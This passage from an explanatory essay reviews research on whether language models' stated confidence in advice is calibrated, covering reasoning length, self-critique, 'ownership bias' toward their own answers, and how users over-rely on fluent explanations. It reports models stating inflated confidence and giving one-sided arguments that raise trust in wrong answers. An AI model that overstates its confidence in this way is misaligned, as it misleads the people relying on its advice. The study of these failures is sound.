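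On the factual questions, longer reasoning did not raise accuracy enough to match confidence. Qwen2.5 declined to answer 2,492 of them, while the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, declined only 76. On the questions that only R1-Distill-Qwen attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%.

Yoon and colleagues had found that R1-Distill-Qwen was better calibrated than Qwen2.5 on factual questions. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the questions differed in difficulty, since both models answered over 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but almost none of the SimpleQA questions. The other likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage instead of a label. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage nearly disappeared on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed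 slightly on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374). The engineer also asks for a percentage, so the less favourable results are probably the better guide.

### Giving one model more time

Comparing different models mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of training. A cleaner test is to change how long one model reasons.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to predict these labels from the statements alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose labels that were 6% too confident on average with no thinking and 21.3% too confident with 384 tokens of thinking. When it predicted expert ratings of whether substances and other exposures cause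 cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens of thinking.

The model was estimating the experts' confidence rather than its own, so this is not calibration in the usual sense. It could label a statement "very high" and be only 30% sure the label was right. But the task resembles scoring a criterion, where the model judges how strongly the evidence supports a claim such as "career prospects are better in Toronto". If thinking makes a model overrate evidence, its scores may become too extreme before it states any confidence.

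The results do not fully support the title's warning about over-reasoning. Both overconfidence figures come from the bottom 2% of a range that extended to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little thinking, a gain of ten statements, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Web search raised accuracy to 88.3%, far more than any amount of thinking did, although the search may have found the original sentences with their labels.

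Tests of newer models from 2026 show a milder effect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 200 multiple-choice questions. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121). Some of the improvement from low to standard effort may have come from GPT-5 solving more of the maths problems rather than from better calibration.

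*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on forecasts of real quantities, such as the size of a silver shortage. Models gave ranges that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges did.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
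| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | – |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Three of the four models became somewhat less overconfident with more effort. A score that penalises wide ranges also improved, so the models did not just widen their ranges. GPT-5.1 did not improve overall. Models could search a news archive in most of the benchmark's tests. If they could do so here, some of the gain may come from finding more evidence.

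More reasoning effort did not help when models had to estimate little-known statistics without looking anything up. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked nine reasoning models questions such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Across all the models, ranges became wider with more effort but did not contain the true value significantly more often. Some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort, which complicates the comparison.

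Extra reasoning can combine facts the model knows but can't supply missing ones, which is why it helps more with solvable problems than with uncertain facts. In the engineer's case, the model can work out how living costs affect a salary, but it can't determine by reasoning whether the partner will be happy in Toronto.

The distinction has exceptions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. Confidence given afterwards was often better calibrated. But on logic problems, which have definite answers, Sonnet's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it solved them. Its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, meaning its confidence ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

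Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to an early guess and then becomes more confident as it writes text that agrees with it. Their experiment adds little support because it used 47 trick questions, only 42% of the responses were usable, and they tested the larger of their two models only without reasoning. Contrary to their proposal, the smaller model's overconfidence fell from 49 points to about 25 with more reasoning. They also report an ECE of 0.015 at the highest reasoning level, which is impossible if confidence exceeded accuracy by 25 points on average.

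### How an argument becomes a number

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of commitment in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They had small Qwen3 models answer common-sense multiple-choice questions and judge whether messages were safe. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision.

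The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to another answer. The models switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases and were still almost certain. The token probability mostly reflected the preceding text, as it does after a scorecard with scores of 7.8 and 6.1. An engineer who pasted in someone else's scorecard might get an equally certain recommendation.

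Yaldiz and colleagues also compared two ways of training these models. On common-sense questions, the largest model started with 80.5% accuracy and 16.8% ECE. Supervised training on correct answers, without written reasoning, raised accuracy to 81.3% and cut the ECE to 6.0%. Reinforcement learning, which kept the reasoning, raised accuracy to 83.8% but lowered the ECE only to 14.8%.

This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning improved calibration, but they measured stated percentages, not token probabilities. The two studies also trained their supervised models differently, one to write out reasoning and the other to answer directly. Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

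A stated percentage need not follow the argument so closely, but it often fails to reflect information about reliability in the model's internal activity. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models were overconfident on factual questions, while a probe of their internal activity at the end of the reasoning was much better calibrated. Training Qwen3-14B to state confidence in line with the probe cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar kinds. The paper also cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

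If the same is true of advice, the engineer's 90% may mostly indicate that the model has settled on Toronto.

### Looking for what is missing

Advice often involves several good options, which a test with one correct answer doesn't capture. The engineer could accept the job, ask for a one-year contract, or propose working partly from Lisbon. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with multiple solutions, where they had to find every timetable that satisfied a set of constraints or every group of numbers with a given sum. The researchers compared each model's confidence in its list with the share of valid solutions it had found.

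Ordinary models with short reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78% on the timetables in all three model families tested. They found few of the solutions, yet their confidence scores were close to 100%. Reasoning models did better in every family. OpenAI's o4-mini reached an ECE below 10%, but the open reasoning models stayed above 56%. Some of the calibration error could come from models rating whether their listed timetables were valid rather than whether any were missing.

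Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence in this experiment, and the reasoning models became less confident as the number of possible solutions grew. The ordinary models remained confident even as they missed more of them. Zeng and colleagues also found that longer reasoning on science questions came with both lower accuracy and lower confidence. The model probably writes more here because the problem is hard, so its lower confidence is appropriate. When a user demands ten criteria, the text gets longer whether or not the decision is hard, so its length no longer indicates difficulty.

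Guan and colleagues also tried adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after an ordinary model's first answer. The model found more correct solutions, and its overconfidence fell slightly. Pooling the answers from 32 separate runs helped one small reasoning model much more. The share of timetables it found rose from 10% to 50%, but its ECE only fell from 77% to 64%. Yoon and colleagues found that adding just "Wait" to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve calibration. The longer prompt may help because it suggests that something is missing. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) similarly suggests that a model may need to explore its range of possible answers in writing before it can report its uncertainty reliably.

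Considering alternatives therefore explains more of these results than the length of the reasoning does. A model can fill in every cell of a scorecard for Toronto and Lisbon without reconsidering its first preference, even though the format appears to consider alternatives. The engineer would probably learn more by asking for the best case for staying in Lisbon, and for any option missing from the table, before asking for a percentage. None of these experiments tested that prompt on a personal decision.

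## Does self-critique correct a model's overconfidence?

The engineer can also tell the model to check its work after it has recommended Toronto with 90% confidence. The check might improve the recommendation, or it might keep the recommendation and make the percentage more accurate, and a model can do either one without the other.

The model in the earlier example made 100 recommendations at 90% confidence, and 70 proved right. Lowering its confidence to 70% removed the overconfidence and improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, but the advice stayed the same. A review that raised the number of right recommendations to 75 and left the confidence at 90% would improve the score just as much, but the model would still be 15 points overconfident.

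A more useful review would lower confidence mostly in the 30 wrong recommendations, because the engineer could then tell which advice to distrust.

### Second thoughts about the answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reconsidering an answer could make it worse.

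Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions on reading comprehension, school maths and causal inference, then review their answers without new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on the yes-or-no reading questions, where 20 of 28 models did worse.

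The largest gain on maths came from a weak starting point. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 17% to 43%. But those 44 were 19% of the answers it had gotten right at first. Whether a review pays depends on how many answers there are to spoil:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and $h$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. For Llama 3.1 8B, $r$ was 35% and $h$ was 19%. At those rates, a model that started with 80% of its answers right would lose about 8 points, and one that started with about 65% right would break even. Better models usually spoil fewer answers, but they also have fewer wrong answers to correct. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 maths answers right, then corrected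 27 and spoiled 31, although a length limit cut off much of its reasoning.

The wording of the review prompt matters too. Zhang tried five review prompts with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while prompts that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable. It found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but some of the methods it tested used outside feedback or extra training. Reasoning models gained little, perhaps because they already check their work as they write. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and tested whether they could find and fix their errors. This is easier than ordinary self-correction, so a model that fails is unlikely to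 do better when it also has to find the answer. The study also found that, beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' finding no longer holds as a general rule, but on many questions a model that reviews its answer may still make it worse instead of better. These results concern only the answer, and a model can keep the right answer while its stated confidence becomes less accurate.

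### What training does to confidence

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it to follow requests and chat. This second stage, called instruction tuning, affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The paper measured a model's confidence in each option as the probability the model assigned to that option's letter. The table shows averages over the six models.

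| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning made the models a little more accurate but tripled their calibration error. The chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's, increased that error slightly more. The engineer is using an instruction-tuned model in a chat, which is the worst-calibrated of the three arrangements.

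This result seems to conflict with what Alur and colleagues suspect, that training on human feedback makes models' forecasts too timid. Quiz questions may differ from forecasts because a model can have memorised the answer to a quiz question.

### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in an answer because it appears to be their own. They showed each instruction-tuned model a question with an answer already supplied, in one version in the assistant's previous turn and in the other in the user's message. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be right.

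They collected the ratings in three ways: by asking whether the answer was correct and measuring the probability that the model would reply "true", by asking for a percentage, and by asking for one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high".

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answer | ECE, "own" answer | ECE, user's answer | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
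| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Verbal label | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

On average, models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, and their calibration was worse. The gap varied widely. It was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B when the researchers asked for a percentage, and 46 points for Qwen3 30B when they used verbal labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

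Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model in effect treats whatever appears in its turn as something it had good reason to write. If the model were flattering the user, the result would have been the opposite, with more confidence in the user's answers.

Each model rated all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and many of the "own" answers were ones the model would never have chosen. Almost anything that lowers confidence will therefore improve calibration. Confidence was also far too high in both versions. The four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 198% and 315% for "own" answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Assigning 25% to every option would have given a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's message, only the verbal labels did better than that,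 and only slightly, at 0.181.

Further tests partly address this objection. The models also judged single answers to maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. The average confidence gap was smaller on most of these, between 7.5 and 19.6 points, but calibration was still worse for "own" answers with every way of asking.

The prompts' wording may explain some of the gap. For percentages and labels, one version used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

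### Handing the answer back

The proposed remedy is to put the model's answer in a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. Anyone can do this, and it needs no retraining. The engineer could open a new conversation, paste in the recommendation, and ask for the probability that "the recommendation" is right, without mentioning where it came from.

The same bias might affect a self-written rubric, but this is an inference, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers and leave open whether the bias extends to subjective tasks. When the engineer asks for a percentage at the end of the chat, the criteria, weights, scores and recommendation are all in the assistant's turn. If a model rates a single-letter answer more highly because it appears there, it may do the same for a whole scorecard. Some of the rise from 70% to 90% could then come from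 the model grading a longer piece of its own work.

Pasting the scorecard into a user message would change its apparent author but not its contents, and the models Yaldiz and colleagues tested followed reasoning even when it came from another question. It would be better for the engineer to paste in only the facts and the recommendation. The engineer could then add the scorecard in another new conversation and see how much the percentage changes. If it rises sharply, the text of the scorecard is producing the confidence, because the facts are the same.

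There is also the opposite risk, that a model will agree with a recommendation because a user who pastes in "accept the job" may seem to want agreement. Models did not respond that way to quiz answers, but they might when the answer looks like a personal decision.

### Repeating the critique

Models can also be asked to critique their confidence directly. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to reconsider the question, their reasoning and any gaps or ambiguities, then revise both the answer and the confidence. Four models did this five times on six sets of questions, with all the earlier rounds kept in the context.

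Accuracy hardly improved. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on maths. On all the question sets shown, Llama became less confident over the rounds, while Qwen became more confident. Two reasoning models were generally steadier. Repeating the request therefore seems to amplify a model's existing tendency, regardless of how good the answer is. If the engineer's model behaved like Qwen, five requests to double-check Toronto would probably raise the 90% figure.

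Zong and colleagues had more success with training. They collected 2,000 answers from a small model, each with a stated confidence, and gave them to GPT-4o with reference solutions. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each confidence level, explaining for instance that 50% was too high for a wrong answer with hesitant reasoning and that about 20% would be better. The researchers then trained the small model on these critiques. The table gives the ECE for confidence in a specific answer.

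| Model and questions | Before | With self-critique | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, linked facts | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, single facts | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, linked facts | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

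Self-critique raised the calibration error in all six rows, though three of the increases were negligible or nearly so. Training clearly lowered the error on linked facts and maths but not on single facts, where the reasoning contains little for a critic to examine.

The improvement on linked facts may come more from better answers than from more careful confidence estimates. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's ECE fell by 8.5 points there, while its accuracy rose by 8.3 points, from 58.5% to 66.8%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 229 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

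GPT-4o had the reference solutions when it wrote its critiques, so the small model learned from feedback based on the right answers. The engineer's model doesn't have the answers when it reviews its own work.

### Asking for flaws

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, kept the review apart from the original answer. A reasoning model answered a question, and a new session of the same model then read the question, the reasoning and the answer. It could change only the confidence. The researchers compared three prompts:

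- A neutral prompt asked the model to think about the reasoning and rate the answer.
- A stricter prompt asked it to identify the flaws in the reasoning first.
- The strictest prompt also asked for flaws, but withheld the confidence stated in the first session.

Three models answered hard science questions, questions that required linking several facts, and questions about obscure facts. On average across the models, the neutral review made calibration slightly worse, while both prompts that asked for flaws improved it. The improvement was largest on the obscure facts, where the models were right less than 40% of the time. On the easier linked-fact questions, the strictest prompt slightly increased calibration error.

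The averages combine opposite changes in different models. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated overall before the review, became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

One chemistry question, which all three models answered incorrectly, shows the difference. o3-mini's confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral review but fell to 75% and 80% after the two searches for flaws. Claude found no significant flaw in its reasoning, and its confidence was 95% after every review, up from 90%.

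These prompts already described the reasoning as the work of a "first model", which is close to the remedy for ownership bias. The neutral review still failed to help on average, so apparent ownership can't be the whole problem. A fluent argument may persuade the reviewing model regardless of who wrote it.

Asking a model to find flaws in its recommendations could improve calibration even if it finds no errors. Suppose 70% of a model's recommendations are right, and a review finds a serious flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, finding a flaw should lower the probability that a recommendation is right from 70% to 54%, and finding none should raise it to 88%. But if the model always lists flaws because the prompt asks for them, finding some is not evidence about whether the recommendation is right. The model may still lower its confidence in all its recommendations,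 which would improve calibration if it was overconfident but worsen it if it was underconfident. Mei and colleagues did not measure discrimination, so we can't tell from their results whether the model detected errors or just became less confident in general.

Some models are underconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to the ages and sexes of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time in the basic version of the task but stated an average confidence of only 67%. A review that lowered its confidence would have made its calibration worse. DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, with 23% accuracy and 88% confidence.

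Lee also revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. The model with the lowest accuracy and highest confidence named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. This ability to describe a bias after the fact did not go with better judgement in its other sessions. The experiment used only three pieces of writing, so it can't show how common this is. But it gives the engineer a reason not to treat a fluent paragraph about "possible biases in my analysis" as evidence that the percentage is now sound.

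### Doubts about the request

Some uncertainty comes from the question rather than the answer. Zong and colleagues found that models were better calibrated on open-ended questions when they rated their uncertainty about the question as a whole, and on multiple-choice questions when they rated their confidence in the answer they chose. "Should I move to Toronto?" is closer to an open-ended question, especially when the engineer has given so few details.

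Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separated these doubts for models that carry out multi-step tasks. The tasks were online shopping, chores in a simulated house, and using copies of real websites. At each step the model rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, how much the user's request left unspecified. Matsnev compared this method with two simpler prompts that asked for only one confidence rating.

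GPT-5.1's final confidence was useful for ranking attempts by their chance of success in two of the three settings. Depending on the prompt, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.90 for shopping and 0.85 to 0.95 for chores, but only 0.42 to 0.73 on the copied websites. Its stated confidence was much higher than its success rate in all the tests, including two with deliberately vague requests, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. If advice followed the same pattern, the engineer could reasonably worry more about a recommendation given at 60% confidence than about one given at 90%, but the second would probably have less than a 90% chance of being right.

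A score can rank attempts well even when the confidence ratings behind it carry no information. One scoring rule took the geometric mean of the confidence ratings from every step of a task and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 on the chores. Matsnev then replaced the ratings with random numbers and still got 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, and the score fell as the number of steps rose.

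The separate rating for vague requests was more promising, because it triggered a question to the user. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two tests, one on chores and one on shopping. On chores, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 26% under the simplest prompt. On shopping, it asked in only about 10%. Adding these ratings may slightly reduce success. The average across all models and tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0%, though a gap that size could be chance.

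The engineer would probably do better to ask "What haven't I told you that could change this recommendation?" than "Are you sure?". The reply might be a question about whether the partner wants to move, and the engineer's answer would give the model information it could not have found by rereading its scorecard.

### A second model, a fresh start or a new fact

The engineer could also take the recommendation to another company's model, which didn't write it and may list different criteria. Little seems to be lost by using a different model. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could solve a question before they tried it, and found that a model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

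The same study gives a reason not to count a second model's agreement as independent support. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they predicted they would answer correctly. On questions where the models did not all agree, confidence was a very weak predictor of performance. The models made these predictions before answering, so a review of a finished recommendation could turn out differently.

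Another weakness of self-critique is that the model sees its earlier reviews when it writes the next one. Repeated sampling avoids this. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction settles into a stable state as the model's uncertainty falls. A fifth review that agrees with the fourth is therefore weak evidence, because it partly continues the fourth. Five new conversations, each with newly written criteria, can at least reach different conclusions. Averaging separate runs improved Yuan and colleagues' forecasts, while a warning about overconfidence did little in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments. Separate runs can still repeat a shared mistake. Matsnev points out that sampling several times at every step is too slow and costly for many agents, but for one decision about a job it takes a few minutes.

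Nobody seems to have compared self-critique, a second model, repeated sampling and outside evidence on the same set of personal recommendations. Outside evidence has the clearest advantage in principle, because it can correct an error that every model shares. In Lacombe and colleagues' test, web search helped far more than extra thinking, though it may just have found the answers. The engineer could check the permit rules, ask the partner, or ask the firm how its earlier postings went. If three of the last ten people came home early, the engineer has a base rate that reviewing the scorecard couldn't provide.

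## Does structured advice make people more confident than they should be?

The model's confidence could stay at 70% while the engineer becomes 90% sure about Toronto. A page of criteria, weights and scores looks careful, and the engineer may take that as evidence that the recommendation is right. Perfect calibration would not prevent this. If the model's percentage also rises after it writes criteria, the two effects can add up.

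Researchers can measure how readers respond to advice in two ways. They can ask people how likely the advice is to be right and compare the answers with how often it is right, which gives a calibration error and an AUROC for the reader, just as for a model. They can also record how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a choice. Someone can doubt a recommendation and still follow it because they have no better idea.

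Experiments need to report right and wrong advice separately, because anything that makes people more agreeable raises both rates. Suppose people choose between two options and the advice is right a share $a$ of the time. The change in the share of good decisions is then

$$a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ is the rise in how often people follow right advice, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is the rise for wrong advice. If a scorecard raises both by 10 points and the advice is right 70% of the time, people make 4 more good decisions in every 100. If the advice is right half the time, they gain nothing. Pure persuasion can therefore improve decisions when the adviser is good, but it doesn't help anyone notice when the adviser is wrong.

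### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities and chose questions that covered a range from low to high confidence. Participants did not see these measurements.

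In the first experiment, with ordinary explanations, the readers were much worse than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the token probabilities and about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers. The readers' calibration error was also much higher, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because they were overconfident. The models' probabilities contained information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

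A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. A scorecard is usually several hundred words long, so it could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test anything that long.

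The wording "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence and "I am sure" raised it, so one possible remedy was to choose wording that fit the model's token confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the two matched. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved in that subset.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The engineer is in a better position, because if they doubt the choice of Toronto, they could talk to the partner. But the remedy also needs a reliable confidence figure to match, and a token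 probability may not be reliable after the model has written a scorecard.

### Following right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a model's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers included a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

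| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers look plausible. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by almost 5, so they produced about three more good decisions in every 100. When the model was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

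People did better with sources, making about eight more good decisions in every 100, even though they opened a link only about 28% of the time. Sources also made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, but adding an explanation reversed most of that effect.

The explanations also discouraged questions. People wanted to ask the model something further after 65% of wrong answers without an explanation, but after only 28% of those with one. After seeing a tidy scorecard, the engineer might likewise end the conversation before anyone asks whether the partner wants to move.

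Asking for more detail may not help either. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with prompts such as "Explain step by step". In 47 repeat attempts, their confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times, but they changed their answer only 3 times.

The type of explanation might matter more than whether one is given. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves.

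| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as with the two-sided version. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with the two-sided version could be chance.

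Still, I would worry most about one-sided arguments. Participants rated them helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other format, but they performed worst on wrong answers. A scorecard whose criteria favor Toronto is also a one-sided argument, even if it has a column for each city.

### Good models, ordinary decisions

Professional experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were correct, which led the radiologists to trust the system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

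Written reasoning doesn't necessarily undo the harm from biased model output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors, but biased output removed much of the benefit. Adding the model's chain of thought or further analysis did not restore it.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

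The largest test with members of the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider gap. Its 1,298 participants in the UK had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms in medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

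Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

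The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but many participants saw a correct suggestion and left it out, so blind trust doesn't explain this result. Participants also weren't good at picking among the suggestions. Of the conditions they listed, 39% were right, compared with 34% of all those the models had mentioned. Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations and found that participants had begun 16 of them with an incomplete description of the symptoms.

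These models are old now, and newer ones may produce better questions. The experiment also tested ordinary chat, not scorecards. But it shows that a model's test results may not apply to advice when the user leaves out relevant facts. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it has all the relevant facts, and its stated confidence is also 70%. If the engineer forgets to mention that the partner's profession needs a Canadian licence, the stated confidence may still be 70%, but the engineer has no reason to expect the advice to be right that often.

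### What only the reader knows

The engineer knows things that no prompt contains, such as how the partner sounded when the offer came up. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how people use such knowledge when a model shows its reasoning. In a task much like a scorecard, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged candidates rated from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. The formula that determined who should be hired gave personality fit the most weight.

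The model received only the ratings for education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model lacked it. Participants made a decision about each candidate, read the model's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines that all led to the same recommendation.

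In that half, people's final decisions matched the recommendation 77.3% of the time when the model showed no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning, and 81.7% with long reasoning. So people relied on the model more when it showed its reasoning, even though they knew it lacked the most important criterion.

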